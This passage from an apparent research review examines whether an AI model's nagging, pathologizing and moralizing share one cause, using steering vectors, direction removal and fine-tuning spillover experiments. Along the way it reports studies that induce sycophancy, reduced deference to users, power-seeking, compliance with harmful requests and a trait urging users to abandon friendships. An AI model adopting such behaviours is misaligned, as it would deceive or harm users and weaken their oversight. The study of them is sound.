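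Less is known about invariance across model families. The factors that Hunter and colleagues found in their three models matched closely, which is encouraging, but congruence does not take baselines into account. The match is also weak evidence about Claude, which was not one of the three models.

The same problem can arise between releases of one model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* treats comparisons between versions as a question of stability that doesn't require formal invariance tests. That seems too lenient when developers retrain a model between versions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that a treatment directly affecting two of several measures can change the factor structure, and a new stage of training could easily have this effect. If a developer rewarded one release for brief, neutral replies to emotional messages, its pathologizing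 and moralizing might start to vary together for a reason that didn't exist in the previous release.

Full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* notes that researchers disagree about whether comparisons between cultures need it, and that at least one widely used index of human values lacks it. The proportional-shift test does not need full invariance. Baselines can differ between model families without affecting the result, because they cancel out when a tester subtracts one condition from another in the same model. Loadings remain in the difference, so testers should re-estimate them for each family and each major release before comparing them with the shifts.

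## Steering one behavior and watching the others

Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations instead of its prompt. The tester finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to nagging (a steering vector), shifts the activations along it while the model replies, and checks whether pathologizing and moralizing change too. This requires access to the model's internals, so Anthropic can steer Claude but outsiders can't.

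### Building a steering vector

Testers first collect replies that show the behavior and replies that don't. They usually ask the model the same questions under contrasting system prompts, some with instructions to nag and others with instructions to leave the user's habits alone. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used five prompts of each kind and 20 questions, which gave them 200 examples for each of 50 behaviors.

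A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer has its own list of activations. The tester chooses one layer and averages its list over the whole of a reply x, which gives h(x). The steering vector is the difference of means:

v = average of h(x) over nagging replies − average of h(x) over the other replies.

If the two averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the vector would be (3, 0), though real lists contain thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) named such directions "persona vectors". They start from a written description of the trait.

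The tester then gives the model new prompts and adds the vector to its activations at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behavior. Because vectors differ in length, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, scale each one to the activations:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With λ = 0.1, the push is a tenth as large as the activations it alters. They looked for the layer at which steering moved each trait's questionnaire score the most. In Llama-3.1-8B this ranged from layer 5 to layer 18, so a vector that fails at one layer may work at another.

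The two sets of replies should differ only in the target behavior. A model told to nag may also start to moralize, and the vector will then contain some moralizing. Steering with it would increase both behaviors even if they were otherwise unrelated. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping only nagging replies that score low on pathologizing and moralizing.

### The cross-steering table

Once the tester has a vector for each behavior, they add the vectors one at a time and score every behavior each time. The results go in a cross-steering table, with a row for each vector and a column for each behavior. The diagonal shows whether each vector changes the behavior it was made for, and the other cells show its effects on the other behaviors.

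Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, filled such a table for 67 behaviors in each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Only 47 to 52 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behavior they targeted, so the remaining behaviors have a column but no row. The researchers added each working vector at five strengths and collected four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to each behavior's scores against steering strength. Each table entry is the average slope across prompts multiplied by the range of strengths.

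Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects did not come from just any disturbance to the model. But they were so common that a single one is weak evidence of a shared cause. If a nagging vector also raises moralizing, the tester still needs to show that moralizing changes more than behaviors that nobody would attribute to overprotectiveness.

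One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each table. Vectors that made the model show more initiative also made it explain more and add more structure, while concise replies became rarer. In unsteered replies, the largest pattern among the same 67 behaviors explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. Steering therefore creates correlations that hardly exist in the model's normal behavior, and a factor analysis of a cross-steering table would find a large factor that says little about ordinary replies. This is a particular danger for nagging, pathologizing and moralizing, since each adds something that the user didn't request. A vector for elaborate replies could raise all three. (Length alone is not the whole explanation, as it accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.)

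The sign of some side effects also depended on which behavior was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. If a single trait raised both behaviors and each vector mainly captured that trait, both effects would be positive. A tester should therefore measure the effect in both directions for each pair.

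Several controls make the table easier to interpret.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Whether any push of that size changes the scores |
| Several strengths, added and subtracted | Whether the effect grows steadily and reverses with the sign |
| A coherence score for each reply | Whether the model still writes sensible answers |
| Prompts that played no part in building the vector | Whether the effect extends beyond the original questions |
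| An unrelated behavior, such as writing dates with the day first | Whether the vector changes replies in general |

In practice, the strength of the steering and the coherence of the replies matter most. Bas and Novak found that a trait usually becomes more pronounced as steering strength increases, peaks, then weakens as the replies become incoherent. Over all their trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when they told the model how to behave. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80.

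Steering that breaks the model's output can make separate behaviors look as if they share a cause. If subtracting a strong nagging vector turns a third of the replies into gibberish, the rates of nagging, pathologizing and moralizing will each fall by about a third. The rate of nearly every other behavior will fall too, so a drop in the unrelated behavior helps reveal the breakdown. Zai and colleagues discard any setting at which the model completes less than 80% of its tasks, and Ong and colleagues limit each vector to the range in which the text stays intact.

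### Removing a direction

A tester can also delete a direction instead of adding it. Let u be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. Direction removal replaces the activations h with

h − (h · u)u.

The dot product h · u, the sum of the products of matching numbers, measures how far the activations h extend along the direction u. For activations of (5, 1) and a direction of (1, 0), h · u is 5, and removing the direction leaves (0, 1). Subtracting a fixed amount of a vector can push the model into the opposite behavior, but removal leaves nothing along that direction, positive or negative. If the model depends on the direction to nag, it should nag less after removal. If it also pathologizes and moralizes less, while unrelated behaviors stay the same, the direction contributes to all three.

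The same arithmetic can separate two steering vectors. Their similarity is usually given as a cosine,

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ × ‖w‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. The part of v that lies along w is called its projection on w. Subtracting the projection leaves

v − ((v · w) / (w · w)) w,

which is orthogonal to w. With a cosine of 0.6, the remainder has 80% of the original length, so the tester should scale it back up before comparing effects.

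This seems to provide a simple test. Subtract the moralizing vector's share from the nagging vector, steer with what remains, and conclude that the behaviors are separate if only nagging rises. But the conclusion may be wrong. Suppose a model has an overprotectiveness direction g, which affects all three behaviors, and directions n, p and m, which affect only nagging, pathologizing and moralizing respectively. All four have length 1 and are orthogonal. If the nagging vector is g + n and the moralizing vector is g + m, their cosine is 0.5, and the subtraction gives

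(g + n) − 0.5(g + m) = 0.5g + n − 0.5m.

Let each behavior rise by one point for every unit of g and every unit of its own direction. Steering then has these effects:

| Vector added | Nagging | Pathologizing | Moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging vector, g + n | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder, 0.5g + n − 0.5m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moralizing doesn't change because the remainder raises it through g and lowers it by the same amount through m. The rise in pathologizing shows that the common cause still exists.

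If moralizing rises after the subtraction, overlap between the two vectors can't fully explain the increase. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applies this check to models trained to link two behaviors. In those models, steering one behavior brought out the other, which didn't happen in the original model.

Subtraction can also weaken a vector. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made overlapping vectors for agreeableness and openness orthogonal, and the results became much worse. The overlap may have produced much of the vectors' effect.

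Removing directions one at a time can miss something that several of them share. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered what models report about their own appetite for risk, using several families of vectors, including one derived from risk dispositions and another from Big Five profiles. Removing the other families' directions individually left these two with 72% and 76% of their effects on average, but removing them together left only 7% and 33%. Individual removals alone would have made the vectors seem largely independent.

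### The agency-axis study

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to separately steer five traits of an AI agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to take bold or unfamiliar steps) and deference. Yap concluded that the five traits share "One Agency Axis".

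Yap derived steering vectors from linear probes instead of differences of means. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations in terms of a few active features out of thousands, first converted the model's activations into features. Yap then trained a linear probe for each trait, a weighted sum of the features that predicts whether a prompt was meant to bring out a lot of the trait or a little. To get the steering vector, Yap converted the probe's weights back into the model's activation space.

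The model worked through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs in all. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector at strength 2 cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised all other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls was about one standard deviation between runs (effect size 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43).

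The full cross-steering table gives the effect sizes for all five vectors at strength 2.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.52 |

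Every vector raised autonomy and lowered deference, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap infers that all five act on the same disposition, which governs whether the model acts independently or defers to the user.

Much of this pattern comes from how autonomy and deference were scored. A run scored 1 for autonomy if the model never asked the user anything, and 1 for deference if it asked at least once. The two columns therefore show the same result with opposite signs, as Yap acknowledges. A model that does nothing also counts as autonomous. At strength 5, the autonomy vector stopped the model from using any tool in any scenario, which would earn a perfect autonomy score. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effects on autonomy, at 1.29, but neither significantly increased tool use, so they seem to have stopped the model from asking without getting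 it to act.

Yap replies that the tool-use and risk scores come from independent counts and show the same pattern, but the counts aren't fully independent. Each run had at most five turns, so asking a question left one fewer turn for anything else. The risk score is the share of tool calls that run code or write files. A model that runs code once scores 25% if it also asks three questions and 100% if it asks none.

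The deference vector is the hardest to reconcile with a single axis, because steering toward deference made the model ask less and act more. The prompts for this vector may explain this, since they defined deference as taking instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions. A model that behaves this way may do the task without asking questions. The vector may therefore have worked as intended, while the score, which counted questions, measured something other than deference.

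The remaining evidence is that the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference each increased the number of actions, with effect sizes from 0.62 to 1.00. This could reflect a shared disposition, but Yap reports no comparison with random vectors, and some of the steering vectors were very large relative to the activations. The tool-use vector at strength 3 was 12.8 times the activations' typical size. The vectors also led to different kinds of actions, which would be missed by counting only whether the model acts. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% were web searches.

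Two of the five vectors failed by Yap's standards. The persistence probe was the least accurate, and its vector did not reliably redirect the model's behavior at any strength. The risk-calibration probe explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels for new prompts, slightly more than the 79.2% explained by the tool-use probe, which used the same layer and autoencoder. The tool-use vector increased the number of actions, but the risk-calibration vector did not reliably do so. So a direction can predict a trait accurately without giving control over it. Yap calls the risk-calibration direction "causally inert", which is too strong because its vector sharply reduced the model's questions to the user.

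The two directions were also almost orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.017 between the probes' weights and −0.065 between the resulting vectors, but both reduced the number of questions. Orthogonal directions can have the same effect if later layers combine them. For example, if a later layer responds to the sum of two numbers, adding 1 to either has the same result, although the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. So near-orthogonal vectors for nagging and moralizing would not rule out a shared mechanism in later layers.

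The timing of the steering also mattered. The autonomy vector had no significant effect when Yap added it only during generation and not while the model processed the prompt. This may be specific to Qwen's unusual architecture, but it is a reason to steer during both stages before reporting that a behavior didn't respond.

### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophancy, which many researchers treat as a single trait, consists of separable behaviors. They studied three behaviors. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it accepts a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the correct answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. Genuine agreement is accepting a true claim. Sycophantic praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the model agrees with the user.

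The researchers built their examples from arithmetic and simple facts. They combined true and false claims with replies that did or didn't contain praise, so that the behaviors wouldn't always occur together in the data. For each behavior, they computed a difference of means at every layer.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, although it rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The model apparently represents agreement first and distinguishes true claims from false ones in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same overall structure.

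They then steered three of the models. The table gives the average change in the target behavior over all layers, in percentage points, followed by the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (other: 1.0) | 8.7 (other: 0.4) | 9.3 (other: 0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (other: 1.5) | 4.1 (other: 0.2) | 3.9 (other: 0.0) |
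| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (other: 0.6) | 7.6 (other: 2.2) | 38.8 (other: 7.9) |

The researchers call a layer selective if steering there changes the target behavior by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as it changes any other behavior. They count side effects smaller than one point as one point, so that a tiny side effect can't produce a huge ratio. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this standard, depending on the model and behavior.

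These results separate praise from agreement more convincingly than they separate the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement (with false claims) upward and genuine agreement (with true claims) downward. But a single direction for agreeing with the user would produce the same pattern, because adding it could raise only agreement with false claims, and subtracting it could noticeably lower only agreement with true ones. The experiment does rule out a vector that merely makes the model give wrong answers, because adding that vector would have reduced agreement with true claims.

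A harder set of questions, based on popular misconceptions, avoids this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its replies and with a true one in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and with true ones by 0.1. Adding the vector for genuine agreement raised agreement with false claims by 0.9 points and with true ones by 2.9. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement have separate directions, though the effects are small.

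The results were mixed in longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. The sycophantic vector made the model give in earlier, by 0.26 turns compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. But both vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 for the sycophantic vector and 0.10 for the genuine one.

The praise measure also has a weakness. The researchers made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and had a classifier rate the result. This shows whether the model describes users more flatteringly, but not whether it would volunteer praise in an ordinary reply. A similar test for nagging that made the model complete "You should" would show what advice it gives, but not how often it gives unwanted advice.

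### When one vector moves several behaviors

Other researchers, including Chen and colleagues in the persona vectors paper, had already steered "sycophancy" with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this works even if agreement and praise are separate behaviors. A vector made from examples that mix the two overlaps with the direction for each, so adding it increases both.

A test for overprotectiveness would have the same problem. Suppose the tester averages the vectors for nagging, pathologizing and moralizing, and adding the average raises all three behaviors. If there is no shared trait and the vectors are n, p and m, the average still raises each behavior by a third of a point. If the trait exists and the vectors are g + n, g + p and g + m, the average raises each behavior by one and a third points. Either result would look like evidence of the trait, because the tester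 doesn't know in advance how large the effect should be.

A fourth behavior can show whether the first three share a trait. Suppose overprotectiveness would also cause needless warnings, and the tester leaves warnings out of the average. The average vector then raises warnings by a full point if the model has the trait and leaves them unchanged if it doesn't. The replies used to build the three vectors must contain no needless warnings, or the average will include them anyway. Vectors for elaborate replies could also raise warnings, so it would be useful to compare a fifth behavior that adds length without concern for the user, such as telling anecdotes.

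Although praise is separate from agreement, it may share a cause with social sycophancy, which is implicit affirmation such as validating the user's feelings or accepting the way they frame a problem. *Sycophantic Praise*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, suggests that praise and social sycophancy reflect "the same underlying tendency to flatter and affirm users" and differ mainly in how explicit they are. The steering results are compatible with this view because they concern agreement. But neither study steers a model toward validation, so the shared tendency remains a hypothesis.

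Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of applying two persona vectors at once. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as humor, optimism and sarcasm. With some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. This happened only when the model showed neither trait strongly by default. Some of these pairs may have pushed the model too far, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the traits oppose each other. The researchers used the highest strength for both vectors, and the sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either one.

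The model's defaults also affect what a cross-steering table can show. All nine traits tested for agents, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were already strong in both models before steering, so they had little room to rise. Over-pathologizing is a better candidate because it was one of ten undesirable traits for a clinician that neither model showed by default.

### How reliably behaviors respond

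Steering works much better for some behaviors than for others. Bas and Novak compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with instructing it directly. For personality traits, steered replies scored 90.8 out of 100 for the target trait, and instructed replies scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviors, such as deception and sycophancy, steering scored 71.3 and instructions scored 69.4. But for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for instructions. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a general disposition but can't supply knowledge. Nagging and moralizing sound more like dispositions, so they should respond fairly well to steering, while pathologizing may also need some clinical vocabulary.

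An average effect can hide many failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that between 3% and 50% of test cases moved in the wrong direction, depending on the behavior. If a nagging vector increases nagging in most conversations but reduces it in a third of them, a small average effect on moralizing would be hard to interpret, because it might come from the conversations in which nagging fell. Testers should therefore compare the changes in each conversation as well as the averages.

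Each pair of contrasting examples gives its own small difference in activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions, which a tester can calculate before steering anything. If the differences for nagging point in different directions, nagging may be several behaviors under one name. The size of the difference between the two sets of replies is less useful for predicting success. Across the 50 behaviors Bas and Novak studied, its correlation with the effect of steering was −0.045.

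The prompt can also override a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), directions for the Big Five traits detected personality well but did not reliably change it, and explicit descriptions of personality in the prompt consistently overrode them. A system prompt that tells the model to respect the user's choices might therefore hide a link between nagging and moralizing that would appear without it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering for values. Probe directions for different values were almost orthogonal and detected which values a text emphasized, but steering with them had a negligible effect.

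### Cosines as evidence

Many researchers compare steering vectors without using them to steer a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, calculated the cosine between a sycophancy vector and vectors for six personality traits in small Llama and Qwen models. Sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion. They propose that a high cosine may mark a trait as a major contributor to sycophancy, and planned causal experiments to test this. Until someone runs such a test, the alignment may be explained more simply by an enthusiastic tone shared by the examples of both traits.

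Cosines are poor predictors of side effects. In Ong and colleagues' tables, the cosine between two behaviors' vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in how steering one behavior changed the other, and the best of five alternative formulas reached only 23%. No measure of this kind could do very well, because the cosine is the same whichever behavior is steered, while in many pairs steering one behavior increases the other but steering the other decreases the first.

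The cosine between two vectors sometimes correctly predicts the direction of a side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a positive cosine, and steering toward nervousness also raised carelessness, by 18% as much as it raised nervousness. But a small overlap between the two vectors could produce this effect without any deeper shared trait.

A low cosine is no more conclusive than a high one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors built for the same behavior, from the same examples but with different styles of prompt, had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 yet steered about equally well. So if a nagging vector and a moralizing vector have a cosine of 0.1, the tester should first check how similar two separately built nagging vectors are. If their cosine is also about 0.1, the tester can't tell from the comparison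 whether nagging and moralizing are related.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Even if adding a direction reliably produces a behavior, that direction may not be part of the mechanism that normally produces it. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran both tests on Gemma-2-9B. They used system prompts to create three kinds of sycophancy: warm accommodation, flattery to gain approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They ran each prompt on the same 948 situations and subtracted the activations under a neutral prompt to isolate what the sycophantic prompt had added. From these differences they extracted up to eight main directions for each kind.

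Adding the eight directions to neutral runs recovered 98% of the full shift toward flattery, 86% of the shift toward warm accommodation and 40% of the shift toward avoiding conflict. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs hardly mattered. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much the model's predictions for the next word changed, and compared this with removing random directions and with setting the whole layer to zero:

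necessity = (change from removal − change from random removal) / (change from zeroing the layer − change from random removal).

The result was below 0.07 for every kind of sycophancy, where 1 would mean removing the directions was as disruptive as wiping out the layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents these behaviors redundantly, so other parts can make up for the loss.

However, the removal was fairly mild, because it affected one layer at a time and only the last position. The model could have recovered the same information from earlier words. Zeroing a whole layer is also a very demanding comparison, because it removes information about grammar and topic along with sycophancy. So a direction could matter a great deal for flattery and still score low. A fairer test would remove the direction at every position and in several layers, then score complete replies for flattery.

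The three kinds also had much in common. Their strongest directions were almost parallel, and they differed in weaker ones. A simple classifier could still identify the kind perfectly from the activations, just as two people can share most of their features and be easy to tell apart. Being able to distinguish nagging from moralizing in the activations would therefore not rule out an overprotective trait behind both.

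For the three habits, the most informative removal test would use ordinary conversations, with no instruction to nag. The tester would remove the direction that the three vectors share and compare the result with removing a random direction. If all three habits became rarer while coherence and unrelated behaviors stayed the same, the model would be using something along the shared direction to produce them. If none of them changed, the trait could still exist, because the model might be able to produce the habits in another way. If only the nagging decreased, the direction would matter for nagging, but the tester would have no evidence that it matters for the other two habits.

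## Training one behavior in and watching the others

Unlike steering, which changes a model's replies only while someone is adding the vector, fine-tuning changes the model itself. This is closer to what happens between two releases of a chatbot. To test for a shared cause, the tester fine-tunes a model to nag, using examples that contain no diagnoses or sermons, and measures whether it now pathologizes and moralizes more. The tester then fine-tunes the original model to moralize and measures the nagging. Spillover is the change in one behavior when the tester deliberately induces a different one.

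### How large spillover usually is

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover between their 24 traits. When they raise trait A and measure trait B, the spillover is

S(A → B) = z_B after raising A − z_B before.

z_B is the average of the judge's log-odds scores for B over the test questions, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for single questions. If the average log-odds for moralizing rise from −2.0 to −1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the spillover is 0.4.

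Two of the four methods change the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning uses the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

Across 237 successful runs, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target trait, ignoring direction (median ratio 0.27). Runs that changed the target more also changed the other traits more. So if training raises nagging by 2 points and moralizing by 0.5, the two behaviors may be no more related than two traits picked at random. As with steering, the tester needs unrelated behaviors for comparison.

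Supervised fine-tuning did not raise agreeableness or caring about the user in either chat model. The results don't include those runs, which would have been the most relevant to nagging.

### Separating spillover from drift

Some of this spillover is drift, the change that comes with almost any fine-tuning. To estimate it, Hunter and colleagues predicted how training on trait A would change trait B by averaging the changes in B after training on each of the other traits. These predictions used no information about A, yet their rank correlation with the actual spillover from supervised fine-tuning was 0.58. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35, even though it could read the trait definitions and test questions.

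They also fine-tuned three copies of each model on examples designed to show no particular trait. Predicting that every run would resemble this neutral training gave a correlation of 0.34. The two estimates of drift differ considerably in size, as in these results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Average change after training on other traits | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
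| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |

A tester who subtracted only the neutral result would still see care for the user drop by 0.65 after an average run, and might mistake this for a specific effect of the target trait. But the average over other traits may overestimate drift, because the list includes spitefulness and narcissism, and training a model to be spiteful could directly reduce its care for users. It is safer to report both comparisons, and to choose unrelated behaviors that don't all shift the result in the same direction.

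In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model toward its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes part of what post-training taught. That effect could easily mislead someone looking for a common cause. If Claude learned to nag, pathologize and moralize in post-training, almost any later fine-tuning might weaken all three, even if they had nothing else in common.

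The model that writes the training examples matters too. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on neutral answers from three other models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen3-8B and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 0.38 with Nemotron's, which was no better than chance. If Claude writes the nagging examples, the student may pick up some of Claude's other habits, so Claude should also write the neutral examples, at about the same length and in the same tone.

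Training in the opposite direction provides another control. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning to make five small models talk as if they had feelings and a sense of self, then repeated the training with the sign of the reward reversed. Each pair of runs started from the same random values, and they trained five pairs for each model. Suppose that drift changes a behavior by d in both directions, while the target changes it by s in one and by −s in the other. Then

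S₊ = d + s and S₋ = d − s, so (S₊ − S₋) / 2 = s.

Comparing the two models cancels the drift only if training in each direction causes the same amount of it. Ishikawa and colleagues tried to be cautious about this, usually by choosing a reversed model that had moved less from the original than its partner had. A difference between the two models also doesn't show which one changed. If a nagging model moralizes more than one trained to leave users alone, the second may simply have stopped moralizing.

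### What a shared trait predicts in reverse

If overprotectiveness causes both nagging and moralizing, training on either should raise the other. A simple model shows by how much. Let f be overprotectiveness, with a loading of a on nagging and b on moralizing, and let n and m be the parts specific to each behavior:

nagging = af + n, and moralizing = bf + m.

Training takes small steps that change each variable in proportion to its effect on the target score. A step of size η (eta) toward nagging raises f by ηa and n by η. The two scores then change as follows:

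- nagging: η(a² + 1)
- moralizing: ηab.

A step of the same size toward moralizing also raises nagging by ηab, so the spillover is symmetric. If the loadings are 0.8 for nagging and 0.5 for moralizing, training either behavior raises the other by 0.40η. Nagging training raises nagging itself by 1.64η, and moralizing training raises moralizing by 1.25η. The spillover is therefore 24% of the target's change when nagging is trained and 32% when moralizing is trained. The typical ratio of about a quarter is thus compatible with a fairly strong shared trait, but doesn't prove that one exists.

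If the link runs only one way, with pathologizing leading to nagging but not the reverse, training a model to pathologize will increase its nagging, but training it on replies that nag without pathologizing won't necessarily increase its pathologizing.

Hunter and colleagues tested whether spillovers are symmetric by using the effect of training trait A on trait B to predict the effect of training B on A. The rank correlation was 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, some effects were much larger in one direction than in the other. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12.

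These results count against the idea that linked traits generally reflect one disposition that any training will move. They are weaker evidence against a shared trait behind any particular pair, partly because the forecast doesn't subtract drift. Drift alone would lower Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user by about 0.99 when it is trained to claim sentience, and raise its claims of sentience by about 0.72 when it is trained to care for the user. These expected changes have opposite signs however the two traits are really related. One set of demonstrations may also show its target trait more cleanly than the other. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the differences will be due to chance.

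Reinforcement learning may be more symmetric because the model learns from its own replies. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(η × its nagging score). For a small η, the average moralizing score on the same prompts changes by about

η × covariance(nagging, moralizing),

where covariance is a correlation before dividing by the standard deviations. The result is the same if we exchange the two behaviors. In supervised fine-tuning, another model writes the demonstrations, so their side effects depend on what that model happened to include. Hunter and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, symmetry under reinforcement learning is also weak evidence of a trait, because differences in reply length could produce the covariance.

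The shared-trait explanation also predicts that the other behaviors will change in the same proportions whichever method the tester uses, since every method would raise nagging by raising overprotectiveness. In practice, the pattern of spillover from supervised fine-tuning was more similar across models than across methods. It correlated at 0.71 with the results of supervised fine-tuning on the other two models, 0.58 with system prompts on the same model, and 0.42 with reinforcement learning on the same model.

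The figure of 0.71 suggests that experiments on one model can help predict side effects in another. But shared demonstrations and shared drift would also make the models agree. The lower figures suggest that much of the spillover depends on the method used to raise a trait, which a single disposition would not explain. These figures pool hundreds of pairs of traits, though, and a few pairs could still behave as we would expect if they shared a disposition.

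### Planting a link between two behaviors

The origin of the links in these experiments is unknown. *Behavioral Couplings* creates its own links to see how a spillover test performs when a link is known to exist. It calls a link between two behaviors a behavioral coupling if fine-tuning a model on one brings out the other.

Each of the three invented characters has two behaviors. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science as a rubber duck would and urges people to give up their human friends.

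For each character, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with a similar amount of ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the text, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior. For Ducky, these were science questions with duck-like answers. Finally, they asked the model ten questions about the second behavior, sampled ten replies to each, and had a judge model count the replies that showed that behavior.

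The second behavior appeared in 0% of replies with the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. With both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the character and on whether the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20B. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships go.

Similar training on other behaviors had little effect, so drift can't explain this. The researchers took the Qwen models that had read the documents and trained them to prefer cats or eagles, to be keen on chemistry or artificial intelligence, or to explain science like a schoolteacher or Mickey Mouse. The models learned these behaviors perfectly, but the second behavior appeared in 0% to 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the linked behavior.

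The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents make part of this result less surprising. They state that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. By that rule, a model trained to like eagles should not favor acacias. The instructions for the other two characters contain no such rule, but training was selective for them too.

The researchers then tried several other ways of bringing out or suppressing a linked behavior in Qwen3.5-9B.

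| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the first behavior in a system prompt, measure the second | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steer toward the first, measure the second | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Same, after removing the overlap between the directions | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Train on the second, measure the first | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Unlearn the second, train on the first, measure the second | 0% | 0% | 0% |
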